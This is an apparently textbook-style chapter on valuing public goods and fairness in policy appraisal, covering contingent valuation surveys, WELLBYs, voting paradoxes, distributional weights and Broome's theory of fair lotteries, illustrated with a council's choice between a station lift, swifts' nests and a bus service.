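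Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 3,656 adults. They described the Gulf before the spill, the cause of the accident and the damage. They then explained a programme to prevent another spill from causing the same damage, which they said would otherwise happen within 15 years. They named a one-time tax that each household would have to pay and asked the respondent to vote for or against the programme. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five tax amounts and one of two lists of damage. The shorter list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and the longer one added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

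| One-time tax | Votes in favour, shorter list | Votes in favour, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Nobody in this survey named a sum, so the researchers had to work out an average from the votes. With the longer list, 57.7% of people would pay at least $15, 48.8% would pay at least $65, and so on. A cautious estimate credits each person only with the highest of the five taxes they would accept. To calculate it, multiply each percentage by the step up from the previous tax and add the results:

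0.577 × 15 + 0.488 × 50 + 0.380 × 70 + 0.346 × 130 + 0.281 × 170 ≈ $152

The published figure is $153 a household. Multiplied by 112.6 million households, it gives $17.2 billion.

The method understates what people would pay, since someone who would pay $130 is counted as paying $65. But the total also depends on which taxes the researchers chose. Votes on the highest tax contribute almost a third of it. If the survey had stopped at $265, the estimate would have been about $105 a household, or less than $12 billion in total.

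The yes-or-no format is meant to give people a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose the programme is worth $100 to someone and the tax is $65. If she thinks the government might act on the survey, voting yes can only help her get something she wants at that price. To encourage that belief, the Deepwater Horizon team wrote to each household on official letterhead to explain that the study mattered for policy. Asking for a voluntary donation would instead give her a reason to exaggerate, because she could promise money to get the programme started and then leave others to pay.

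### Choice experiments

Researchers usually use a contingent valuation survey to price one package. In a choice experiment, they describe several options by the same features, including cost, and ask people to choose. They then vary the features and ask again.

Suppose the council asks residents to choose between leaving the station alone and building lifts of various designs, which would destroy different numbers of nests and add different amounts to a household's tax. The analyst looks for a formula that predicts the choices. An invented one is:

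score = 0.6 (if wheelchair users travel unaided) − 0.05 × nests lost − 0.03 × tax in pounds

In the usual model, the chance that someone picks option A over option B is e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the options' scores. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the coefficient on tax gives the feature's value in pounds. Unaided travel is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = £20 to a household, and each nest is worth about £1.67. A lift that destroys six nests is therefore worth £20 − £10 = £10. At a tax of £10, its score is zero, the same as leaving the station alone, and the model predicts that half the residents will choose it.

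The council would learn more from this than from a single price, since it could see whether a design that spared the nests was worth the extra cost. But the formula assumes that people trade one feature against another at a steady rate. Someone who always chooses the option that lets wheelchair users travel unaided, whatever it costs, has no such rate, and the analyst has to average that person in with everyone else. Asking several questions also weakens the incentive to answer honestly. Carson notes that a truthful vote is the best strategy only if the answer does not affect later offers, and people who face a series of questions may suspect that it does.

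### Do people pay more to save more?

If a survey measures how much people value birds, people should usually offer more to save more birds. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to a shopping mall what they would pay to stop birds dying in oil. One group read that 2,000 birds would otherwise die, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88. Critics concluded that people were giving a standard sum to a good cause and ignoring the number of birds.

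Carson replies that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Respondents who cared about the survival of the population had little reason to distinguish between these. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger one. That answers the charge that people ignored the quantity. Officials still have a problem, because if every bird's death is bad in itself, 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000, and respondents who cared about percentages did not take this into account.

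Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found a related effect in a 1992 telephone survey in Vancouver. They asked one group what they would pay for a broad range of environmental services, including disaster preparation. They asked a second group about disaster preparation only, and a third about only rescue equipment and trained staff. The median offers were $50, $50 and $25, although each good was a small part of the one before. When the researchers asked the first group how much of their offer should go to rescue equipment and staff, the median was $1, compared with $25 in the group asked only about that good. Kahneman and Knetsch called this effect embedding and suggested that people were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause.

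Defenders dispute both the label and the explanation. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, researchers have used "embedding" for several effects, some of which economic theory predicts. For example, people who have already paid for one good have less money for the next and may feel less need for it. Bishop (2018) finds scant evidence that good feelings cause embedding and suspects that it is not limited to surveys. These replies explain why the value should fall, but a fall from $25 to $1 would be surprisingly large for people who had spent only $50.

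Peter Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, proposed a stricter check. Suppose one sample of residents would pay £30 to save both the nests and the meadow, and another would pay £25 to save the nests alone. A third, told that the nests are safe and that they have already paid £25 for them, would pay £25 more for the meadow. The separate amounts add up to £50, but the first sample would pay only £30 for both, so at least one of the answers must be wrong. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed this test, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for cost-benefit analysis. Carson objects that respondents find it hard to imagine they have already paid for something, and that students in an experiment failed the same test with coffee and pizza. But a government that adds up the results of separate surveys needs the parts to match the whole. If it priced the nests,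 the meadow and twenty other causes one at a time, the total could be more than residents would pay for all of them together.

The method has done better on the simpler test of whether people offer more for a larger good. Carson counts 30 comparisons in which they did. In surveys about pollution off Los Angeles and mining near an Australian national park, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. The Deepwater Horizon result is less clear. The average was $136 for the shorter list of injuries and $153 for the longer one, and the $17 difference has a standard error of about $9. The researchers' formal tests on the votes support the conclusion that the longer list mattered. Nobody knows how much more people ought to offer to protect dolphins and corals as well as birds, so these tests can reveal a badly flawed survey but can't confirm that its figure is right.

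### Would people really pay?

Survey respondents may overstate what they would pay when they don't actually have to pay it. Researchers call this hypothetical bias and study it by asking one group to pay for something and another group only to imagine paying. A review cited by Carson found that the imaginary offers were typically 1.35 times the real ones, though a few were much higher. Carson doubts that this applies to a good survey, because respondents believe their answers could lead to a real tax.

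Carson and colleagues also compared surveys with estimates from behaviour, such as what people spend to reach a fishing site. Across 616 comparisons, the survey figure was on average 0.89 times the behavioural one, which is good evidence that surveys do not always exaggerate. But this comparison works only when people's behaviour reflects how much they value something, and governments need surveys most for goods like the swifts, where it doesn't. Votes on real ballot measures are a closer test for such goods, since people can vote to protect places they'll never visit. Carson reports that surveys have predicted these votes well, though there are only a few such cases.

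The figure also depends on whether interviewers ask what people would pay to keep a good or what they would accept to lose it. The amount people would accept is often much larger. Hausman counts this as a defect of the surveys, while Carson replies that the same gap appears in markets and that economic theory predicts it for goods with no close substitute. Even if Carson is right, someone has to choose which question to ask, and asking residents what they would pay to keep a clean river implies that they do not already have a right to it. A survey cannot determine who has that right, although the answer may make the river's estimated value several times larger or smaller.

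Some people object to the question and answer zero because they think the polluter should pay, because they distrust the government or because they think it wrong to put a price on wildlife. Researchers call these protest answers and use follow-up questions to find them. Suppose 80 residents offer an average of £10 for the nests, and 20 write zero because they think nobody should have to pay the council to leave birds alone. The average is £10 if the analyst drops the 20 and £8 if the analyst counts them as zeros. Both figures misrepresent the 20, who may care about the nests more than anyone else in the sample. The council should at least report how many people protested and why.

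### The NOAA panel and the dispute since

The Exxon Valdez case made the method's reliability worth billions of dollars. Exxon sponsored research that concluded it was unreliable. The US Department of Commerce then appointed a panel, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to advise its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In 1993 the panel found that good studies could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for assessing damages in court. Its main conditions were that researchers should:

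- interview a random sample in person;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote on a programme with a stated cost;
- ask what people would pay, because what they would accept is usually higher;
- remind people of similar goods and of what else they could buy;
- ask why they voted as they did;
- show that a separate sample would pay more for a larger good;
- prefer the lower estimate when the design leaves a choice.

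Almost twenty years later, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless". He thinks respondents often have no settled preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solve the problems with scope, hypothetical bias and the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up, Hausman would give such studies "zero weight in public decision-making". The OECD notes that he would rather rely on experts, who could decide, for instance, what it would take to restore a habitat after an oil spill.

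Carson answers that a rule based on habitat alone could allow a developer to destroy every wetland in San Francisco Bay in exchange for restoring some prairie in Nebraska. Experts can judge which habitats are alike, but not how much the public minds losing one. Carson also relies on the argument from omission, but Hausman can reply that experts and Congress could assign weight to a habitat without a survey. The economist John Whitehead (2013), who posted a reply to Hausman that he wrote with colleagues, claimed only that the debate was still open.

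A team including Carson repeated the Exxon Valdez survey with a new sample two years later and got almost the same answer, although Hausman's suspicion that people improvise their answers would suggest erratic results. People could still be improvising in predictable ways, as they do when the wording of a question sways them. On Legal Planet, Dan Farber imagines a project that would kill a thousand sea otters. People may answer one way if asked whether saving the otters is worth $5 million, another way if asked for 50 cents each from ten million people, and a third way if asked about humanity's stewardship of nature.

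A careful survey gives decent evidence that many people care about a good and would give up something for it. It gives much weaker evidence of exactly how much they would give up, especially when the good is unfamiliar. Exxon paid for much of the early criticism of these surveys and governments paid for much of the defence, so both sides had reasons to reach the conclusions they did.

British policy is closer to Hausman's view. In the 2026 edition of its manual, HM Treasury warns that answers to such surveys are "often biased or inconsistent" and tells officials to use them only when they lack robust evidence from behaviour. That rule is sensible for a house near a park, but there is never any evidence from behaviour for passive use value, so surveys are the only way to put a price on it. British officials already rely on surveys for the value of a year of life in good health, which is a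 very important figure.

### Can a survey price a moral conviction?

People often vote for a programme like the one in the Gulf because they think it is right, rather than because they expect to gain from it. Posner and Sunstein propose counting what people would pay to honour such convictions. They admit that this is "jarring", since we don't normally find out what morality requires by asking what people will pay, but they use the amount only to measure the loss to someone who suffers when dolphins do. They take no position on whether contingent valuation can measure that amount reliably.

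The proposal also extends to cases where nobody can identify a concrete harm. Some Americans, for instance, think genetically modifying food is wrong whatever its effects on health, and Congress has required labels on such food. People might be willing to pay only small sums, because they have limited budgets and many causes to support.

The main objection is that a moral conviction is a claim about what is right, and can be mistaken. A jury does not decide whether a defendant is guilty by asking what each juror would pay for a guilty verdict. If a resident says it is wrong for staff to carry passengers up the steps, the council should ask whether she is right. Her income and the number of other causes she supports have no bearing on that. Posner and Sunstein report a similar view, that officials should take moral commitments seriously but consider them separately from costs and benefits.

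Posner and Sunstein can reply that they are measuring her distress, not whether she is right. But distress is hard to separate from principle in a survey. In the Gulf survey, a distressed voter and one who supported the programme purely on principle could both have voted yes to the same tax, and the researchers would have counted them alike. Posner and Sunstein would count only the distressed voter's money, so by their own standard the $153 may include a good deal of money that should not count. The figure shows how much sacrifice people will accept for the Gulf, and a government has reason to know that, but it should not treat the whole sum as a loss of well-being.

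### Valuing life satisfaction

British officials can also reach a price without asking anyone to think about money. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and analysts estimate how unemployment, noise or flooding affects the answers. One point on this scale for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, academics at the London School of Economics developed the approach.

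The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, published in 2021, values a WELLBY, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. A scheme that raises each participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points is therefore worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person per year. The *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets the lower end of the range to match the official value of a year of healthy life, and bases the upper end on research into what people would pay for greater satisfaction. The method therefore still depends on willingness to pay, even though nobody asks the people affected to name a sum.

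Estimates based on life satisfaction can differ a good deal from those of a payment survey. Researchers working for Anglian Water linked survey answers on life satisfaction to flood records. At the official rate, the loss from sewage flooding came to about £145,000 per home, compared with £101,500 from stated preferences. The UK government suggests that this is partly because the life satisfaction method used floods that people had lived through, while the payment survey asked about reducing a risk. That may be a reason to prefer the life satisfaction figure, since people often misjudge how an event would affect them, although some of the estimated effect may have had causes other than the floods.

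Analysts also have to assume that moving from 3 to 4 on the scale is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone. These assumptions are stronger than those behind an ordinary ranking, and nobody can check them directly. The UK government also accepts that the method is poor at capturing small changes in risk, or benefits to people who don't use a good, so it would be little help with the swifts.

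The method is little help in deciding whether to build the lift. Suppose 30 wheelchair users benefit. At a discount rate of 3%, the £43,000 shortfall over ten years is equivalent to about £5,040 a year, or £168 for each of them. At £13,000 a point, the lift would be worth building if it raised their average life satisfaction by 0.013 points. The average answer of 30 people varies by far more than that through chance, so the council could not tell whether the lift had this effect. The method works best for large changes that affect many people.

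Alexandrova (2022), in *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, objects to using a single figure for everything people care about. She imagines a town considering a public library that, the evidence suggests, would make residents better informed but worsen their mental health. An expert could offer to avoid a debate by estimating the library's effect in WELLBYs, which are based on people's ratings of their own lives. But people who rate their own lives have not been asked which of the two effects matters more for their town, so the town cannot learn this from their ratings. Alexandrova would publish several indicators and let residents debate priorities when the indicators conflict.

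Supporters reply that an imperfect measure is better than none and that WELLBYs need not be the only thing that counts. That is a fair defence of using the WELLBY as one indicator among several, but not of deciding by it alone, because a town that relies on that single figure has already chosen life satisfaction over knowledge.

The official value has not changed since 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She pointed to the existing version and announced no new one (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). That October the World Wellbeing Movement, a campaign group, complained in *Wellbeing and the Budget* that departments use the guidance in a "limited and inconsistent way".

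### Rankings, votes and testimony

A government can also ask people what they prefer without mentioning money. The simplest way is a vote, which can lead to a different decision from a price even among the same people. In the Gulf survey, the average household would pay at least $153 for the programme that prevented the longer list of injuries, but a tax of $65 won only 48.8% of the votes. At that price, the programme would pass a cost-benefit test because a minority would pay much more, but it would lose under majority rule. Votes count equally, so neither richer people nor those who care more get extra weight.

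When there are three or more options, majority votes can also form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. Suppose three councillors rank the lift, the meadow and an evening bus as follows.

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Lift | Meadow | Bus |
| Baker | Meadow | Bus | Lift |
| Clarke | Bus | Lift | Meadow |

Ahmed and Clarke prefer the lift to the meadow, so the lift wins by two votes to one. Ahmed and Baker prefer the meadow to the bus, so the meadow wins the second vote. But Baker and Clarke prefer the bus to the lift, so the bus wins the third. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each councillor ranks the three options consistently.

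Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the council first votes between the lift and the meadow, and then between the winner and the bus, it will get the bus. If it starts with the meadow and the bus, it will get the lift, and if it starts with the bus and the lift, it will get the meadow.

Switching to a points-based voting rule does not solve the problem, because removing a losing option can change the winner even when nobody changes their mind about the remaining options. Suppose three residents rank the lift first, the meadow second and the bus third, while two rank the meadow first, the bus second and the lift third. If the council gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the meadow wins with 7 points to the lift's 6. If the bus company then withdraws, a first place earns one point and a second place none, so the lift beats the meadow by 3 to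 2.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, proved that the trouble is not confined to these two rules. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group while meeting three conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two;
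- no single member's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because its ranking can be inconsistent, and the points system fails the second condition. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which contain no information about how strongly anyone feels or how one person's loss compares with another's, so it does not show that groups cannot make reasonable decisions. Adding up money or WELLBYs avoids the problem by supplying that information, but it assumes that a pound or a WELLBY counts equally for everyone. A council that distrusts this assumption can still vote, but it should publish the full rankings so that residents can see whether the winner depended on the order of the votes.

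Testimony can give a council information that votes and prices can't. A wheelchair user can explain what is humiliating about using a station, and her account may show that the council has been considering the wrong solution. But her account can't show how many others feel the same way. People who come forward may be unrepresentative, and those who have adapted to bad conditions may not complain. The council can therefore use testimony to learn what is at stake and write better survey questions, then survey a random sample to find out how widely the concern is shared.

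### Does deliberation make judgements more stable?

If people invent answers because they have never thought about the question, giving them time and information may help. In deliberative valuation, a group hears evidence, questions experts and discusses the choice before its members state what they would pay or agree on a recommendation. Political scientists have studied a similar exercise, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers the same questions before and after a discussion.

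Opinions often change a lot. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998, and the average share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. A government that had acted on the first answers would have underestimated the support for renewables among people who knew more about them. But the change doesn't show that the later answers were settled, since another weekend with different speakers might have changed them again.

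There is better evidence that discussion makes majority cycles less likely. Cycles cannot occur if everyone places the options along the same line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that the rankings had moved closer to this pattern. The effect was larger on issues the public had thought about less, and it did not depend on people coming to agree. Participants seem to have learned what they disagreed about.

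Discussion can also make people surer of what they already thought. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, to discuss climate change and other disputed issues. Each group moved further in the direction it already leaned, and its members agreed more with one another afterwards. Their views may well have been more stable, but only because nobody had challenged them. A council that wants to learn from a discussion about the station should therefore choose participants at random, include people who use the evening bus as well as people who use wheelchairs, and record each participant's views beforehand.

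## How can fairness enter the evaluation?

If the council takes the £43,000 for the lift from the evening bus budget, the bus passengers may call the decision unfair. They may mean that they are poorer than the people who gain, so the same sum matters more to them. An analyst can account for this by giving more weight to each pound gained or lost by a poorer household. But the passengers may also mean that the council had promised to keep the bus, or that it decided without asking them. Giving their losses more weight doesn't address those complaints.

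### Why a pound counts for more in a poorer household

Distributional weights rest on an assumption about how the value of extra money falls as income rises. An extra £100 may keep a poor family's heating on for a month, while a rich family might not notice it. Economists usually describe the fall with a single number, the exponent ε in this formula:

value of one more pound = k ÷ y^ε

Here y is income and k is a constant. If ε is 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everybody. If ε is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound. HM Treasury uses 1.3, a figure from a review of international evidence, so doubling income cuts the value of an extra pound by 59%.

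The weight for a group compares the value of a pound to its members with the value of a pound to a household on the national median income, m:

weight = (k ÷ y^ε) ÷ (k ÷ m^ε) = (m ÷ y)^ε

The constant k cancels, so an analyst doesn't need to know how much well-being an extra pound produces, only how fast that amount falls as income rises. The Green Book's formula is (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3.

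Suppose the national median income is £35,000. A policy gives £100 to a household in a group with a median income of £20,000 and takes £150 from a household in a group with a median of £70,000. In an ordinary analysis, this is a net loss of £50. The poorer household's weight is (35,000 ÷ 20,000)^1.3, or about 2.07, and the richer household's is (35,000 ÷ 70,000)^1.3, or about 0.41. The gain counts as £207 and the loss as £61, so the weighted net gain is about £146. On these assumptions, the policy does as much good as giving £146 to a household on the median income.

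| Exponent | Weight at £20,000 | Weight at £70,000 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −£50 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.71 | +£26 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | +£100 |
| 1.3 | 2.07 | 0.41 | +£146 |
| 1.6 | 2.45 | 0.33 | +£195 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 0.25 | +£269 |

This policy passes with any exponent above about 0.32, so people who disagree about the exact exponent can still agree about the policy. The choice of exponent matters more when the loss is larger. If the richer household lost £600, an exponent of 1.3 would give a net loss of £37 and an exponent of 1.6 a net gain of £47.

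The £600 case also shows that weights can justify a wasteful way of helping people. If the government instead took £200 from the richer household and gave it to the poorer one, both would be better off than under the policy. This objection is strong if the government would actually make that transfer. If it would not, the transfer is not a real alternative, but spending £600 to deliver £100 is still a good reason to look for a cheaper method.

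HM Treasury tells officials to adjust incomes for the size and make-up of each household before they calculate weights, because £35,000 goes further for one person than for a family of four. Officials must also show the weighted figures beside the unweighted ones. Even adjusted income is a rough guide to how much someone needs money. Two people who live alone on £35,000 get the same weight, even if one of them spends much of it on taxis and wheelchair repairs.

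Weights also cannot account for effects that have no price. The analyst has no figure for the passengers' dignity, and so has nothing to multiply by a weight, however poor the passengers are.

### Giving priority to people who are worse off

A weight of 2.07 corrects for the fact that a pound buys more well-being at a low income, so someone who cared only about total well-being would want to use it. It doesn't imply that a poorer person's well-being matters more than anyone else's. Acland and Greenberg call such multipliers "utility-weights" in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*.

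Prioritarianism goes further by giving a gain in well-being itself more weight when it goes to someone whose life is going worse. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, one of its main defenders, argued for weighting in American regulation in *Factoring Equity into Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2021).

Suppose Farah's well-being is 4 on some scale and Green's is 49. A government can raise Farah's by 5 points or Green's by 10. If it maximises the total, it will help Green. A prioritarian might instead add up the square roots of people's well-being. Farah's square root would rise from 2 to 3, and Green's from 7 to about 7.7, so the prioritarian would help Farah.

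This formula requires better measurement than an ordinary sum does. If an analyst adds 100 to everyone's score, each gain stays the same size. But Farah's square root rises by only 0.24 and Green's by 0.40, which reverses the recommendation. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore has to know what a life with zero well-being would be like.

Research also cannot show how much priority the worse off should have. Studies of how people save and insure themselves give some evidence of how fast the value of money falls as people get richer, but the degree of priority is a moral judgement, like the one some health services make when they give extra weight to severe illness. If an analyst includes this priority in the exponent, by using 2 instead of 1.3, readers cannot tell how much of the weight comes from evidence and how much from the analyst's moral view.

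### The American dispute over weights

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), since withdrawn, let American agencies use distributional weights and set the exponent at 1.4. An agency could treat the weighted estimate as its main result or as a supplement, but it also had to publish the conventional estimate. OMB objected to calling the conventional estimate "unweighted", because adding up dollars gives each dollar a weight of 1 no matter who receives it.

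*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist, 2025) reports that eight of the nine experts who reviewed the draft, including Blomquist, wanted the conventional estimate to remain the main one. Of those eight, Kenneth Gillingham strongly supported weights as an optional extra, while W. Kip Viscusi wanted OMB to delete the section on them. The ninth, Christina Romer, took no clear position on which estimate should come first, but asked agencies to publish costs and benefits for each income group before anyone applied weights.

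A common complaint was that a weighted total hides what it combines. A reader who sees only "+£146" can't tell whether a policy makes society richer, or whether the poorest tenth gain at all. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), proposes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* to present efficiency and distribution separately, as American analysts do for tax policy, and leave the weighing to decision-makers. Cordes also doubts the theory behind the weights, because even if each person values extra money less as they grow richer, it doesn't follow that a rich person values it less than a poor person does.

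The argument does have that gap, because nobody can observe two people's well-being on a common scale. But treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone also requires an assumption about how people compare, and a less plausible one. Kenkel replies that the conventional total is meant to show whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, not to measure well-being. In Kenkel's invented example, one rule brings $100 billion to the richest fifth of Americans and another brings $25 billion to the poorest fifth. An agency that prefers the second rule has judged that the redistribution is worth losing 75% of the gains, which is again a judgement Kenkel would leave to elected officials and the public. This division of labour is coherent as long as nobody treats the $100 billion as settling which rule is better, since winners who could compensate losers usually don't.

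Reviewers also noted that agencies already weight some benefits implicitly. Agencies use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, although poorer people would generally pay less to reduce a risk. Suppose a poorer person would pay $50 to remove a small risk and a richer person would pay $200. An agency that values both reductions at the $125 average counts the poorer person's safety at two and a half times what that person would pay. To avoid weighting these benefits twice, OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to them.

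The economist Daniel Acland, who took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the US government's official journal, has since answered the complaint that weighting is impractical. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective at assessing government* (Acland, 2025) sets a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for the exponent and keeps every weight between 0.2 and 5. Without such limits, a few very poor households could determine almost every result. Acland admits that the limits are arbitrary and mainly wants analysts to agree on some.

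*A population‐level approach to distributional weighting* (Acland and Raphael, 2025) describes the method in more detail. It works even when nobody knows what a rule is worth to each household, because the analyst needs only a measure proportional to that value. For a rule on testing cosmetics that contain talc, Acland used records of household purchases and assumed that the heaviest buyers would bear the most cost. The households that paid most were poorer than those that benefited most, so a dollar of cost had a higher average weight (about 1.96) than a dollar of benefit to consumers (about 1.40). If the rule brought consumers $10 million of benefits for $9 million of costs, it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but fail a weighted one, with weighted benefits of about $14 million and weighted costs of about $17.6 million.

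Weighting changed other results much less. A rule to protect workers from heat had a benefit-cost ratio of 1.18 before weighting and 1.29 after, because the workers it protected were not especially poor. Teachers in Head Start, a federal programme for young children from poor families, had an average weight of only 0.71, because many of them live with someone who earns much more. Acland had expected a weight well above 1. Such surprises are a good reason to check who actually gains and loses, but the checks also require assumptions. In the talc analysis, for example, the weight on companies' costs was close to 1 partly because Acland assumed that charities which own shares spread their benefits evenly across the population.

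Another problem is that the average weight tends to be above 1. In *Equity weighting increases valuations when using real-world data*, Burlile and Maniloff (2024) found this in one policy setting. Take three households with incomes of £17,500, £35,000 and £70,000. With an exponent of 1.3, their weights are 2.46, 1 and 0.41, so a benefit of £100 to each counts as £387 in total instead of £300. An agency that weighted a policy's benefits but not its costs would make the policy look better even if the same three households paid for it equally.

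Most of this argument is still about what governments might do. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 analyses of proposed policies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union from 2016 to 2020. Five used distributional weights, all of them British and mainly concerned with income transfers. Only three of the 907 calculated net benefits for any group.

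Both sides of the American dispute want agencies to publish results by group, and that reform is more urgent than weighting. Readers who can see that one group gains £100 and another loses £150 can apply any exponent they choose, including zero. A weighted total published without those figures would deserve the reviewers' suspicion.

### What people are owed

Income weights treat two people on the same income alike, even if the council owes something to only one of them. Suppose the council has a single £1,000 grant for adapting a home. Davies and Evans have the same income and would benefit equally, but last year the council promised the grant to Davies. The total benefit is the same whoever gets it, and so is the distribution, since one household gains £1,000 and the other gains nothing. It would still be unfair to give the grant to Evans.

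Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out and defends John Broome's theory of fairness, which explains the difference through claims. Someone has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them is a duty owed to them. Claims can come from needs, rights, promises or debts of gratitude. Not every reason is a claim. Pleasing the neighbours may be a reason to give Evans the grant, but the council doesn't owe it to Evans to please them.

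According to Broome, fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. This is easy to calculate when the claims are debts. If a bankrupt firm owes one supplier £20,000 and another £10,000 and has £15,000 left, it should pay them £10,000 and £5,000. But proportional shares require a ratio scale, which most claims lack. The council may be sure that a promise gives Davies a stronger claim than Evans but be unable to tell whether it is twice as strong. With only a ranking, it can still treat equal claims equally and refuse to put a weaker claim ahead of a stronger one, but it can't calculate anyone's exact share.

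Fairness in this sense depends only on how people fare relative to one another. If two people have equal claims and neither gets anything, the council has treated them perfectly fairly. A prioritarian would see nothing good in that result, since it makes nobody better off. Broome agrees that giving them nothing is usually wrong, because claims should also be satisfied and the good would go to waste, but he treats these as separate reasons that can outweigh fairness. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome 1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. Broome holds that tossing a coin would be the only fair way to choose, but that one should save the five without tossing it. A government that accepts this theory can therefore admit that a decision is unfair to someone and still defend it.

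### Why toss a coin?

Suppose Davies and Evans have equally strong claims to the council's only accessible flat. The housing officer could give it to Davies outright or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Davies gets the flat | Evans gets the flat |
| Give it to Davies outright | Davies gets the flat | Davies gets the flat |

If the flat would do either of them 10 units of good, giving it to Davies is worth 10. The coin toss is also worth 10 (½ × 10 + ½ × 10). Both policies leave one person with a flat and the other without, so they don't differ in distribution either. Yet most people would think the coin toss fairer.

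In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this to argue against John Harsanyi, who had tried to derive utilitarianism from a few axioms about rational choice. One of Harsanyi's axioms implies that if two outcomes are equally good for society, any lottery between them is as good as either. Diamond objected that this ignores the value of giving each person a "fair shake" (quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*).

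A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. "Davies gets the flat after a fair draw" and "Davies gets the flat because the officer picked Davies" are different outcomes, and the second includes a wrong to Evans. If that wrong counts as a loss of 1 unit, giving Davies the flat outright is worth only 9, and the ordinary calculation favours the coin. But someone has to decide how large the loss is. *Fairness and risk attitudes* also points out that the reply leaves open how to redescribe outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction.

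Broome's explanation is that the coin gives equal claims an equal chance. It is still second best, because one applicant gets the whole flat and the other gets nothing. When claims differ in strength, Broome favours a lottery with unequal odds, as Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replying to critics. If Davies's claim were twice as strong as Evans's, Davies would have a two-thirds chance. The critics object that such odds are almost impossible to work out. This is a serious problem for unequal lotteries but a much smaller one for equal lotteries, because the officer only needs to judge that neither claim is clearly stronger.

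Governments sometimes draw lots. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in a public health insurance programme for poor adults, so it chose names at random from a waiting list. A draw can be worth its small administrative cost even though it adds nothing to the total benefit, but it is fair only among people whose claims are about equal. An officer who put Davies into a draw with someone who already had an accessible home would ignore a difference in their claims.

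### Fair procedure and equal standing

Many people would call the coin toss fair simply because the officer applied the same rule to everyone. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, identifies the equal and impartial application of rules as a very popular conception of fairness and contrasts it with Broome's.

Two hypothetical councils each move £43,000 from the evening bus to a station lift. One publishes its criteria, hears from both groups of passengers and explains its choice. In the other, the chair decides privately, having promised the contract to a friend. The lifts cost the same, work equally well and help the same number of people, and the same number lose their bus. The bus passengers in the second town can also complain about how the decision was made, even though a proper hearing might have ended the same way.

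Fair procedures matter partly because they often produce better decisions. A council that hears from bus passengers, for example, may learn that some of them have no other way home. But the quality of the decision doesn't fully explain the passengers' complaint. If an investigation later showed that the chair's friend had been the best builder at the best price, the passengers would have less to object to, but they could still object that nobody had considered their case.

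Impartial procedure isn't enough for fairness, because a council can apply a bad rule impartially. For example, a rule that only people who can climb the steps may enter a station treats every passenger the same way but excludes wheelchair users.

Their objection to such a rule concerns their standing as well as their journey. Suppose the council can build a ramp at the main entrance or one at the back, through the goods yard. Both cost the same and get wheelchair users to the platform in three minutes. If the council chooses the back only because some residents would rather not see wheelchairs at the front, it has treated wheelchair users as inferior to other passengers. This example illustrates the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that the point of equality is for people to relate to one another as equals, which an equal distribution of goods doesn't guarantee.

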